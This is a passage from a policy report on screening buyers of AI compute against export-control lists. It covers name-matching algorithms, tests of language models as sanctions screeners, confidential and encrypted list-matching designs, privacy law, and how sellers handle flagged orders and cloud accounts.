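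The same pair therefore scores 71% by one method and 97% by the other. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, a guide to screening software for exporters, reports that most customers investigate matches above a threshold of 80%. At that threshold, a screener would flag Kestler using Jaro-Winkler but not using edit distance. Adding a shared word to both names raises the edit-distance score above the threshold. "Kestler Systems" and "Kestrel Systems" still differ by two edits, but over fifteen characters, so their similarity is 87%.

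Neither score can show whether Kestler is a disguise for the listed company or an innocent business named after its founder.

### How the two US government searches work

The Consolidated Screening List search uses a version of edit distance called Damerau-Levenshtein, which also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit. Stuart Ridgway, an official at the International Trade Administration, gave "star" and "tsar" as an example when the agency introduced fuzzy search. Users who turn fuzzy search off must spell the name correctly. Users can also search by address or country, but a country search leaves out two State Department lists.

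OFAC's search compares names by spelling and by sound. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explains that the search calculates a Jaro-Winkler score for the whole name. It also splits the name into parts and compares each using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, which turns a name into a short code for its sound. The user sees the higher of the two scores. Soundex gives "Kestrel" and the misspelling "Kestral" the same code, K236, but "Kestler" becomes K234. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 and advised users to repeat any tests they had run on the old version, according to its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021).

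OFAC's search tool allows approximate matches only in the name field, so a user who searches for an identity number has to try it with and without hyphens. OFAC also tells firms not to connect automated systems to the tool, so a large provider has to download the data and run its own software. In June 2026, OpenSanctions added an imitation of OFAC's scoring to its software, with an option to lower the score if details such as country or company number disagree.

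### Checking second identifiers

A high name score only means that the seller needs to look at other details. OFAC advises firms to work through a possible match in roughly this order:

1. Find out which list the entry comes from.
2. Check that the customer and the listed party are the same kind of thing. A person does not match a ship or a company.
3. See how much of the name matches. If only one of several names does, such as a surname, the match is not valid.
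4. Compare the full entry with everything known about the customer, and get any important details that are missing.
5. See whether several details are similar or identical.

The third step suits people better than companies. A seller that dismissed "Kestrel Malaysia" because only one word matched could miss a subsidiary.

Even a perfect name match may be wrong. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. An older OpenSanctions program scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, but the men had different fathers and national identity numbers.

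TransUnion, a large US credit-reporting company, caused far more trouble by looking only at names. Its Name Screen product, the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), checked consumers against OFAC's list for businesses that ordered credit reports. If a consumer's first and last names matched those of a listed person, TransUnion added an alert to the report calling the consumer a "potential match". The law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) notes that TransUnion did not compare birth dates, social security numbers or even middle initials.

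Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert in 2011, when he tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he couldn't buy on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). He sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose credit reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors between January and July 2011 could sue over the inaccurate alerts.

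TransUnion could probably have cleared most of these people by checking their birth dates. A stricter name match would not have helped, because the names already matched. For companies, a registration number can serve the same purpose as a birth date.

### Human review and rescreening

Banks usually review alerts in two stages. A first reviewer dismisses obvious false matches under a written policy and passes the rest to an investigator. The policy Huyut used in his test let the reviewer dismiss an alert only on clear evidence, such as an incompatible date of birth or a name that was really different. A different spelling, a missing middle name or a different nationality was not enough.

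The seller has to repeat the comparison when the list changes. Avellar and Grunewald describe customer checks as a screen before export and not a means of continuous monitoring, which is a serious limitation for a provider whose customers may rent chips for years. OpenSanctions' *Tracking data changes with dataset delta files* explains how to keep a copy of a list up to date:

1. Record which version is in use.
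2. Find every version published since then.
3. Download the changes for each version.
4. Apply them in the order of publication.

The seller then compares each new or amended entry with all its current customers and their owners and directors. This is a small job, since an update may contain only a few dozen names. The seller also checks for removals, because it may be able to resume serving a customer who has been taken off the list. The morning update alone is not enough for urgent listings, since a listing can take effect before it appears in the Federal Register, as Megaspeed's did.

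### Recent tests of matching software

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) ran the test closest to screening compute buyers, because they used the names of organisations. The two Federal Reserve researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an identical version, an unrelated one, a plausible variation and a deceptively similar one, for 2,756 comparisons per model. For example, "Mellat Ins. Co." was a variation on Mellat Insurance Company, while "Mellot Insurance Corp." was a different company.

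On average, large language models made 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. Smaller models cut false matches by 80% and detected as many true matches as the larger ones. The larger models were more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield reduced the running time by 45%, with no loss of accuracy, by sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. Slow matching is hardly a problem for a sale that already requires days of ownership research. The improvement in accuracy may be smaller for Chinese companies or for buyers deliberately trying to deceive the software, because the test names came from ten countries that mainly use the Latin alphabet and another language model generated the close variations.

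Smith and colleagues compared language models with OpenSanctions' older matcher on 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Analysts at OpenSanctions had labelled most of the pairs. The older matcher is a simple machine-learning model that weighs 18 features, such as similar names and dates, though the paper calls it rule-based. The methods were ranked by F1, which combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. The older matcher scored 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0%. These scores make the methods look better than they are, because most of the pairs were true matches and a program that declared every pair a match would have scored 87%.

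The error rates are more informative. The table gives results for Smith and colleagues' pairs and for the alerts in Huyut's test, where language models replaced the first human reviewer.

| Test | Method | True matches missed | Different parties wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Older OpenSanctions matcher | 0.6% | About 62% |
| Smith and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.9% | About 4% |
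| Smith and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | About 6% |
| Smith and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | About 3% |
| Huyut | Rule that clears only conflicting birth dates | 0% | 18.0% |
| Huyut | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| Huyut | Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Huyut | Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.4% |

OpenSanctions had deliberately set the older matcher to flag almost every possible match and leave analysts to sort them, which explains its 62%. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged fewer false matches but missed more true ones, about nine times as many as GPT-4o, an older model. A seller therefore can't assume that a newer model will screen better.

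Huyut's figures exclude 21 customers because of an error in the test data. He meant their birth dates to differ slightly from the listed ones, but the dates were far enough apart to count as conflicts under the policy. The simple rule correctly cleared these customers, but the test counted them as misses, which made the language models look about as safe as the rule. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, and no model met the safety standard Huyut had set in advance.

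The models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma mostly mistook typing errors and changes in word order for different names. Qwen usually assessed the details correctly but still cleared the customer. Huyut suggests using ordinary software to compare dates and the model to compare only names, though he did not test that combination. A compute seller could use a model to sort alerts, but a person should review any alert about a large customer that the model would clear.

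The studies by Huyut and by Smith and colleagues offer a chip seller little evidence about matching Chinese company names. Huyut's test covered people, not companies, and only 0.4% of the main names in Smith and colleagues' records were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. Smith and colleagues also found that language models struggled to connect the same name across scripts. A government planning a compute list should test matching on Chinese company names before relying on these results.

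### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Screening software with low error rates can still produce mostly false matches, because barred customers are so rare. Suppose a provider has 200,000 customers, of whom 20 are barred, and its software flags 95% of the barred customers and 2% of the others. It will flag 19 barred customers and about 4,000 others, so only about one flag in 210 will be correct.

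| Customers screened | False-match rate | Barred customers caught | Innocent customers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000, of whom 20 are barred | 2% | 19 | About 4,000 |
| 200,000, of whom 20 are barred | 0.05% | 19 | About 100 |
| 500 very large customers | 2% | Depends how many are barred | About 10 |

At 15 minutes per review, the 4,000 false matches would take 1,000 hours, the 100 would take 25 hours and the 10 would take 2.5 hours. After 200 false alerts, reviewers may also stop checking carefully before they reach a true match.

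The 95% figure is probably too high, because it holds only if barred customers use names resembling those on the list, and the customers most determined to get chips will not.

A longer list also produces more false matches, because the software compares each customer with every entry. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a list of 20,000 entries will flag about 2% of innocent customers, and a list of 500 will flag about 0.05%. A short list of compute buyers would therefore cause far fewer false matches than the Consolidated Screening List.

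A government can't solve the problem by prescribing one threshold for every seller, since the same two names can score 71% or 97% depending on the method. OFAC doesn't recommend a threshold and leaves the choice to each firm, but it does penalise firms whose screening fails. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on the agency's guidance, notes that OFAC cited "fuzzy logic failures" in a case against the money-transfer company MoneyGram and "weak algorithms" in one against the payments company Payoneer. For a compute list, the government could instead set the share of known name variations that a seller's software must catch and let the seller choose a threshold that achieves it.

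The threshold should also depend on the size of the customer. For its 500 largest customers, a provider can set a low threshold, accept ten or even fifty false matches, and have someone investigate each one. For the other 199,500, it needs a false-match rate closer to 0.05%. Raising the name threshold alone would miss too many misspelled names and still flag innocent namesakes, so the provider should keep the name search fairly broad and have the software discard any match that a reliable second identifier, such as a verified registration number, rules out.

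## Screening without exposing the list or the customers

Screening requires someone to compare customers' names with the names on the list. If the government publishes the list, barred buyers can read it. If sellers instead send their customers' names to the government, officials learn who is buying large amounts of compute, which many companies treat as a trade secret. US agencies already use three arrangements to limit this kind of exposure in other fields, and cryptographers have developed a fourth.

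| Design | What the government learns | What sellers learn | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list, matched by each seller | Nothing, unless a seller reports a match or applies for a licence | The whole list | Seconds, unless a name needs review | Barred buyers can read it; some sellers match badly |
| Confidential list sent to sellers | Which sellers have dealt with a listed party | The whole list | Up to two weeks for US banks | One leak exposes every name |
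| Government query service | Every customer that sellers submit | The answer for their own customers | Milliseconds to days | Officials build up a record of the whole industry |
| Encrypted matching | How many customers a seller checked | Which of its customers match, and how long the list is | Seconds to minutes for exact matching | A misspelt name gets through |

### Sending sellers a confidential list

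Sellers can check a public list like the Entity List without sharing their customer records, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur can do this as easily as Nvidia can. US banks also work with a confidential list. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, investigators can ask thousands of banks at once whether they have dealt with particular suspects.

eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* gives the rule, and a fact sheet from FinCEN (2025) explains how it works in practice:

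1. An investigating agency certifies to FinCEN that it reasonably suspects each person or company of terrorism or money laundering, on credible evidence. It must supply enough detail, such as a birth date or address, to tell the suspect from others with similar names.
2. Every two weeks, FinCEN tells its contacts at the banks that new names are available on a secure website.
3. Each bank searches for accounts from the past twelve months and certain transactions from the past six.
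4. The bank has two weeks to report any match. If it finds none, it does not reply.
5. Investigators treat a match as a lead. They still need a subpoena or other legal process to get documents from the bank.

In the 2025 fiscal year, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 13,887 participating institutions returned 64,259 positive responses. If every institution searched for every subject, that was one match in about 1,500 searches. By early September 2025, FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests since the programme began. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) put the total at 9,091 by 23 June 2026.

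Banks are not allowed to reveal that FinCEN has asked about someone. They may use the information to decide whether to keep an account open, but FinCEN's rule does not require them to refuse anyone. A list of barred compute buyers would have to require chip makers and cloud providers to refuse the buyers on it, and those refusals would reveal who was listed.

The bigger difficulty is trusting the recipients. FinCEN's list goes to more than 20,000 contacts, but they work for institutions that regulators supervise closely. Chip resellers have no such supervision, and a barred buyer could own one. A government could not safely send a confidential list to everyone who sells chips, but it could send one to the chip designers, the main server makers and the largest cloud companies. BIS can already do roughly that with "is informed" notices.

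### Asking the government about each customer

With a query service, the list never leaves the government. Licensed US gun dealers, for example, usually submit a buyer's details to a background-check system run by the FBI or a state agency, which tells them to proceed, wait or refuse. The Department of Justice reports that the FBI processed 27,114,169 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year. NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low* (2025) quotes an FBI statement that 94% of federal checks on Black Friday got an answer within minutes. Since 1998, more than two million of over 500 million checks, or about 0.4%, have ended in denial.

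The FBI has three business days to resolve a difficult background check on a gun buyer. After that, the dealer may legally hand over the gun without an answer. In 2019 the system failed to resolve 261,312 transactions in that time, according to *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), by the gun control advocacy group Giffords. Allowing transactions to proceed without an answer would do more harm with chip sales than with cloud rentals, because a provider can stop a rental when the answer arrives.

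Airline screening is the closest precedent for moving from seller-run matching to a query service. Airlines used to compare passengers with government watch lists themselves. Congress told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over the comparison, and TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008) set up the system for doing so. The airline sends passenger details to TSA, which compares them with the No Fly List and a list of people who need extra screening, then tells the airline whether it may print a boarding pass.

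The airlines had been matching passengers inconsistently, as a former Northwest Airlines employee recalls in a TSA article. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulatory Evaluation* (2008) lists more accurate matching, fewer false positives and better security for the list among the expected benefits. TSA also asks for every passenger's date of birth and gender, which helps it distinguish people who share a name.

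The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) found that screening had become more consistent, but there is less evidence that it became more accurate. GAO's *Secure Flight*, the public version of a 2014 report by Congress's auditors, found that TSA lacked timely and reliable information on its matching errors. TSA now says it matches passengers against lists it updates continuously, in milliseconds, starting 72 hours before a flight.

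A compute service would have far fewer customers to check than either of these systems, so officials could review every possible match by hand. They could also use intelligence that they would never show a reseller. But a mistake would do more damage than one seller's mistake does now, because every seller would receive the same wrong answer. To catch customers added to the list after signing up, the government would have to keep their names for as long as they rented compute, or ask providers to resubmit them every day.

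### When secrecy is worth it

Secrecy is most useful while investigators are still watching a buyer. A company that knows it is on a list can move its chips, destroy records and start buying through a new front company. Section 314(a) requests avoid alerting the suspect partly because banks can keep serving it.

The advantage of keeping the list secret mostly disappears once sellers start refusing orders. A buyer turned away by three resellers in a week will guess that it is on the list, and a cautious buyer can first place a small order through a front company to see whether that company is blocked.

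Publication was also useful in the Megaspeed case, because it let Malaysia's trade ministry see the names and respond to the listing, and let critics read the notice and argue about the missing footnote. When a list is secret, outsiders cannot spot a mistaken entry or ask why officials left off a well-connected company. The people on it also have trouble challenging evidence they cannot see.

A government should publish its list, and could keep a small confidential supplement for buyers under active investigation. If a buyer on the supplement placed an order, the query service would tell the seller to wait while officials reviewed it. If the service gave the same answer for some ordinary large orders chosen at random, a delay would not prove that a customer was on the supplement. These delays would inconvenience a few honest buyers, so each confidential entry should expire after perhaps 90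 days unless officials publish it.

### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. Egan and Heim mention that it might help compute providers share information with each other. It could also let a seller check its customers against a secret list without handing over their names.

The Diffie-Hellman version relies on a simple fact about powers. Raising a number x to the power a and then to the power b gives the same result as doing it in the other order:

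(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

Each side chooses a secret exponent. After every step, the computer divides by a prime number and keeps only the remainder. With a large enough prime, nobody can feasibly work out the secret exponent from the results.

Suppose the government's list contains Kestrel, Heron and Osprey, and a seller's customers are Kestrel, Plover and Teal. The prime is 23, the government's secret power is 3 and the seller's is 5.

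1. Both sides turn their names into numbers with the same public function. Kestrel becomes 4.
2. The government raises its numbers to the power 3. For Kestrel, 4³ is 64, which leaves 18 after division by 23. It sends the results to the seller in random order.
3. The seller raises its own numbers to the power 5 and sends them to the government.
4. The government raises the seller's numbers to the power 3 and returns them in the order they came.
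5. The seller raises the government's numbers to the power 5 and looks for any that appear in both sets.

| Name | Held by | Starting number | After the holder's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | Government | 4 | 18 | **3** |
| Heron | Government | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Osprey | Government | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Kestrel | Seller | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Plover | Seller | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Teal | Seller | 6 | 2 | 8 |

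The seller finds a 3 in both sets. It sent Kestrel first, so it knows that Kestrel is the match. It cannot tell that the 6 and the 16 stand for Heron and Osprey, and the government cannot identify Plover or Teal. Anyone could break this example by trying every power, but real systems use numbers about 77 digits long.

Scrambling both lists with a public function and comparing the results would be much less secure, because a seller could scramble every name in Singapore's company register and see which ones were on the list. When the scrambling uses secret exponents, the seller has to send each guess to the government, which can limit the number of guesses.

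The method still reveals how many names each side has, unless they add dummy entries. In this version, the government does not learn that Kestrel matched, so the law would have to require the seller to report it. The cryptography also does not show whether the seller submitted its real customers. A dishonest seller could leave Kestrel out, and only an audit would reveal the omission.

Exact matching takes little computing power or data transfer. To check 200,000 customers against a list of 57,000 names and aliases, about the size of the Consolidated Screening List, the two sides would exchange about 15 megabytes at 32 bytes per number. If each calculation took a tenth of a millisecond, one processor core could finish in under a minute. Google's Password Checkup, launched in 2019, has used a related method on a much larger scale to compare people's logins with more than four billion leaked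 ones without showing Google the logins.

### Names that almost match

Private set intersection in its basic form cannot detect that "Kestler" is similar to "Kestrel", because the public function turns the two names into unrelated numbers and ordinary similarity scores no longer work. The method is much better suited to registration numbers, which should be identical on both sides.

As a workaround, both sides could add shortened versions of every name. If each side removes up to two letters, two names that differ by two edits will always share a version. For example, KESTREL and KESTLER can both become KESTE. A seven-letter name produces up to 29 versions, but a twenty-letter name produces up to 211. If every name had twenty letters, the data in the earlier example would grow from 15 megabytes to about 3 gigabytes, and the computation would take about three hours on one core instead of under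 a minute. The seller would also learn fragments of listed names that resembled its customers' names. Shortening would still not match names spelled as differently as "Hongsun" and "Kestrel".

Cryptographers have built protocols that compare similar items directly. In 2021, Uzun and colleagues published one for searching a private database of faces. Searching 10,000 faces took about 0.15 seconds over a long-distance connection and transferred about 12 megabytes. After some preparation, searching a million took under two seconds and transferred about 41 megabytes. At 12 megabytes per search, checking a provider's 500 largest customers would transfer a manageable 6 gigabytes, but checking 200,000 would transfer 2.4 terabytes. The system compares fixed-length codes made from photographs, so someone would first have to develop codes that captured how similar company names are, including Chinese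 ones.

A seller has little reason to use encryption to screen against a public list, because it can match names on its own computers and tell the government nothing. Encryption is worth considering for a confidential supplement, where it would work best on registration numbers. The seller would make an ordinary query about any very large customer whose number it could not verify.

### Adding up one buyer's purchases

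Encrypted matching may be more useful against buyers who split their orders among providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to identify a customer buying compute from several of them, but each provider would rather not tell its competitors who its customers are.

Two independent organisations could add up the purchases without seeing who made them:

1. Each provider identifies a customer by the registration number of its ultimate parent.
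2. A separate key-holder helps turn that number into a code, using the same trick with secret powers. Every provider gets the same code for the same parent, but the key-holder never sees the registration number.
3. The provider splits the customer's total into two random parts and sends one to each organisation, along with the code.
4. Each organisation adds up the parts it has received for that code.
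5. The two organisations run an encrypted comparison to test whether their combined total exceeds the threshold. If it does, they notify the providers that submitted the code.

The front company described earlier split its order among three resellers to stay below BIS's threshold. The amounts below are in millions of TPP.

| Seller | Actual amount | Part sent to organisation A | Part sent to organisation B |
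|---|---|---|---|
| First reseller | 11 | 40 | −29 |
| Second reseller | 11 | −5 | 16 |
| Third reseller | 11 | 20 | −9 |
| Total | 33 | 55 | −22 |

Neither organisation can work out an order from its own column, but together the columns add up to 33 million TPP. Both can still see how many sellers submitted each code. They could also work out individual orders if they colluded, so one might be a government agency and the other an outside auditor.

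This system would catch a company that split its orders under one name or among subsidiaries it had declared. It would miss front companies with no visible common owner, because each would have a different code. It also depends on the ownership checks finding the same parent each time.

#### The antitrust problem

Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this kind of sharing between competitors. A cloud company that knew how much a customer bought from its rivals could use the information to set prices, or a group of providers could use it to divide up the market. Egan and Heim find it somewhat encouraging that antitrust authorities consider a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats unlikely to cause concern. They recommend official guidance for compute providers, and say that Congress could also pass a law to protect the sharing.

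The comparison with cyber-threat sharing makes the problem look easier than it is, because a sample of malicious software reveals very little about a company's sales. The encrypted totals address more of the problem, since providers would learn only that a customer had passed the threshold. Even that would reveal to a provider that its customer also buys elsewhere, so the notice should go to a compliance team that is barred from sharing it with sales staff.

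Banking law offers a better precedent. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in the 2025 fiscal year, and over 65,000 of their suspicious activity reports referred to the programme, according to FinCEN. Congress could similarly permit compute providers to share information, limited to totals and signs of evasion.

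### What the government would find out and keep

A query service would give officials the name of every large compute customer and the date of each request. If sellers also had to submit order sizes, officials could see which developer was preparing an unusually large training run, perhaps months before it announced a model. A leak could move share prices or help a competitor.

Usage records would reveal more about a customer than a name check requires. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use technical and billing data they largely have already to tell large-scale training from running a finished model. They could not check what data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. For a name check, the seller needs to send only the customer's identity and perhaps a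 statement that the order is above the threshold. It can hold the usage data in its own records in case of an investigation.

Providers can screen names while offering confidential computing because they still know who their customers are. Heim and colleagues think that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, though this needs more research.

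Officials are likely to find other uses for whatever they collect. US banks, for example, must file reports about their customers, and FinCEN gives 464 law-enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies access to its tool for searching those reports. Searches, including automated ones by federal partners, passed 63.9 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Many of them may have been worthwhile, but a company asked to disclose its customers has good reason to wonder who else will see that information.

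Gun checks have tighter rules. The FBI must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. It must also tell state, local and tribal police about a denial within 24 hours, as the Department of Justice explains. But deleting records can interfere with finishing a check, so Giffords wants the FBI to keep records of unfinished checks until it has decided whether the buyer may own a gun. A compute service could delete cleared queries within a day or so and keep unresolved ones until a decision is made. It would need a separate rule for the purchase totals, which require keeping records for a year.

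### Limits under US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches but gives customers little protection for records that a business holds about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), generally requiring a warrant for a week or more of a person's mobile-phone location history. A company's name and its bill for chips are much more like bank records than location history. Detailed logs of what an individual ran on a server would be easier to defend as private.

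The provider has rights of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not get a neutral review of the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. A law that let officials inspect a provider's customer records should therefore allow such a review.

Congress has added limits that the Constitution does not impose. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. Congress also passed a financial privacy law after *Miller*, and the section 314(a) rule specifies that the banks' reports fall within an exception to that law. A compute law should include a similar provision. Until then, providers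 could require customers to consent to screening in large contracts.

### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it applies when a seller checks the directors and owners of Kestrel Systems but not when it checks the company's name. The seller needs a legal basis to check these people. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a US list is not enough. The seller can instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying US export rules, provided that this interest outweighs those of the people it checks. The GDPR sets stricter limits on handling data about criminal convictions, which could affect list entries based on enforcement cases.

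People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a matching service could be making the decision itself if sellers always refused the people it flagged. Sellers could largely avoid the problem by having a trained employee review each match before anyone acts on it, as long as the employee could actually overrule the software.

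The GDPR would be another obstacle to a US query service, because sending it a European director's passport details would transfer personal data outside the EU. A foreign government's demand is not by itself sufficient grounds for such a transfer. With a public list, sellers could do the matching in Europe and avoid the transfer. A European agency could also run the query service for European sellers if the US shared the confidential names with it.

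### Objections to identity checks

Many of the arguments about screening cloud customers came up before the US proposed its identity-check rule in January 2024. The Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021, received 21, and answered them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

Some commenters thought the checks would be useless because malicious users know how to avoid them. Most expected the checks to burden US providers, which collected no standard set of information and normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. The Department accepted that at least some providers would face costs. It proposed standards that took account of a provider's size and risks, and an exemption for those with good security practices. Other commenters had opposed exemptions, which they thought might weaken the rule.

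Commenters also worried about conflicts with the GDPR and California's privacy law. The Department replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That reply was too confident about Europe, where regulators and courts would decide whether an exemption applied. Some companies feared that the power to cut off foreign customers would drive business to foreign providers. The Department said it had tried to keep costs down and had drawn on the Treasury's sanctions procedures, but this did little to address that concern.

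The proposal also raised a civil-liberties problem, because a provider would have to ask every customer something about who they are to tell which ones are foreign. Verifying the identity of every foreign account holder would make it harder for a dissident to run a website from a rented server without leaving a name that a hacker or a hostile government might obtain.

Most of these objections are weaker against a compute list with a high threshold, because a dissident's website does not need 750 H100s and a customer spending millions of dollars has usually already told the provider who it is. Losing customers to foreign providers is still a serious threat. US control over chip supplies gives Washington some influence over those providers, but a customer that objects to US screening can look for one that uses Chinese chips.

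## Acting on a match

When screening software flags a customer, the seller has to pause the order and find out whether the customer is the listed party. The seller can then accept the order, refuse it, or ask the government for a licence. Most flags are false, so the procedure has to clear honest customers quickly as well as stop barred ones.

### From flag to decision

1. Hold the order. Stop delivery, or stop adding capacity to the account, and tell sales staff not to promise a date.
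2. Compare the customer's identifiers with the list entry.
3. Ask the customer for whatever is missing, and check the answers with someone else.
4. Pass the case to a compliance officer who earns no commission on the sale.
5. Release the order, refuse it or apply for a licence.
6. Record the evidence, the decision and the reason. The EAR requires exporters to keep their records for five years.

Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes drink-can machinery, kept selling to a Russian customer while it waited for advice from its bank and outside lawyers. The bank had refused in December 2024 to process payments linked to the customer. According to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*, the company had checked the customer against the US lists and apparently found no match, but its parts needed a licence for Russia anyway. In August 2026 BIS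 announced a $1 million settlement over parts worth about $265,000.

Two invented cases show how the steps work. They assume a dedicated compute list that covers sales and rentals and extends to any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more.

In the first case, Kestler Systems, a German company, orders 1,000 H100s for about $30 million. The server maker's software flags the name because it resembles Kestrel Systems, the barred Chinese company. In the second, Plover has been renting 900 H100s for four months. Kestrel owns 30% of Plover and Heron owns 20%, but only Kestrel was on the list when Plover signed up. The government now adds Heron to the list, which brings the listed owners' combined share to 50%.

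| Step | Kestler's order for 1,000 chips | Plover's cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stop delivery, because nobody could recover the chips later | Freeze new capacity but let current jobs run for a few hours, because the provider can stop them at any time |
| Compare | Registration numbers and founding dates differ, so Kestler is not Kestrel. It could still be a subsidiary, and the delivery contact has a Hong Kong telephone number, so the hold continues | Heron's registration number is the same on Plover's ownership chart and on the list, so the match is real |
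| Ask | Kestler says the number belongs to its freight agent. The German company register shows that the founder, Ms Kestler, owns the firm. A Frankfurt data centre confirms the lease and enough power | Plover says Heron plans to sell its stake. A planned sale doesn't change who owns the company today |
| Escalate | The compliance officer accepts the evidence but not the agent, who could redirect the chips | The compliance officer confirms that the listing is in force and covers rentals |
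| Decide | Release, with delivery straight to the data centre | Suspend the account until Heron sells or Plover gets a licence |
| Record | Keep the register entry, the data centre's letter and the officer's reasons | Keep the ownership chart and the time of suspension, and report the match |

The server maker should check Kestler's name again on the day the servers leave, because the list may have changed since the order.

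Neither seller applied for a licence. BIS's general guidance tells a seller that still has doubts after asking questions to drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. Submitting the facts makes sense if the customer's identity is uncertain, or if BIS reviews applications for that customer case by case. It is rarely worthwhile for a confirmed match under a presumption of denial. BIS reported granting only 16 new licences for Entity List companies in the second to fourth quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

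### Goods already on their way

BIS gave shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026, The Free Press Journal reports. Such grace periods can be narrow. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one from an earlier listing that covered only goods already aboard a carrier and on their way to a port under actual orders on the day the rule took effect. Any goods that had not left by midnight 30 days later needed a licence.

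If the government had listed Kestler under a clause like this while 50 of its 125 servers were on a lorry to the airport and 75 were in the warehouse, the server maker could have finished delivering the 50 but could not have shipped the other 75.

The earlier clause also preserved only the permission a shipment already had. If the Megaspeed clause works the same way, it probably did little for advanced chips, because most shipments of them to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had needed a licence since 19 November. It would have helped shipments of ordinary equipment more.

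A grace period spares carriers and sellers from having to unload cargo because of a rule they could not have foreseen. That is reasonable for most goods, but Kestler's 50 servers would contain 400 advanced chips that nobody could get back after delivery. A compute list could instead require the seller to recall advanced chips that a carrier still holds. Return freight would cost little compared with the cargo's value of about $12 million.

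A seller that discovers its mistake after delivery can still withhold repairs and updates, and may have to. BIS rules prohibit companies from proceeding with a transaction or servicing an item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If Kestler passed its servers to Kestrel and the server maker found out, the maker would need BIS's permission to repair them.

### Cutting off a cloud customer

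A provider can suspend Plover within minutes, but it then has to deal with Plover's running jobs, stored data and prepayments.

The closest precedent for failing to stop a service is the case of Lambda Research, a US company that sells optical design software. Lambda reached a $2 million settlement with BIS in October 2026 over 66 alleged violations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Some involved software updates that remained available to an existing customer after BIS added it to the Entity List. Lambda also sold yearly support subscriptions to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. A cloud contract that renews automatically creates the same risk, so the provider's billing system should renew an account only after the customer is screened again.

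*Running jobs.* A large training run saves its progress regularly, so an abrupt stop usually destroys only a few hours of work. Stopping a finished model that people are using does more harm. A hospital that relied on Plover's model, for example, would need time to find a replacement. A compute list could require providers to stop training at once but allow a week or two to wind down services that others depend on, with no new capacity in the meantime. Providers would have to distinguish training from live services by their usage patterns, and some customers would try to disguise one as the other.

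*Stored data.* Plover's storage may hold accounts and customer records alongside a half-trained model. The training was lawful when Plover did it, so Plover has a fair claim to the model. But once Plover downloads the model, it can continue training on someone else's chips. The provider may be unable to tell what the files contain, and should not have to decide alone whether to release them. The law could give customers a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to retrieve their data, except for any files that officials obtained an order to withhold. The provider should not delete anything in the meantime, because investigators may need it.

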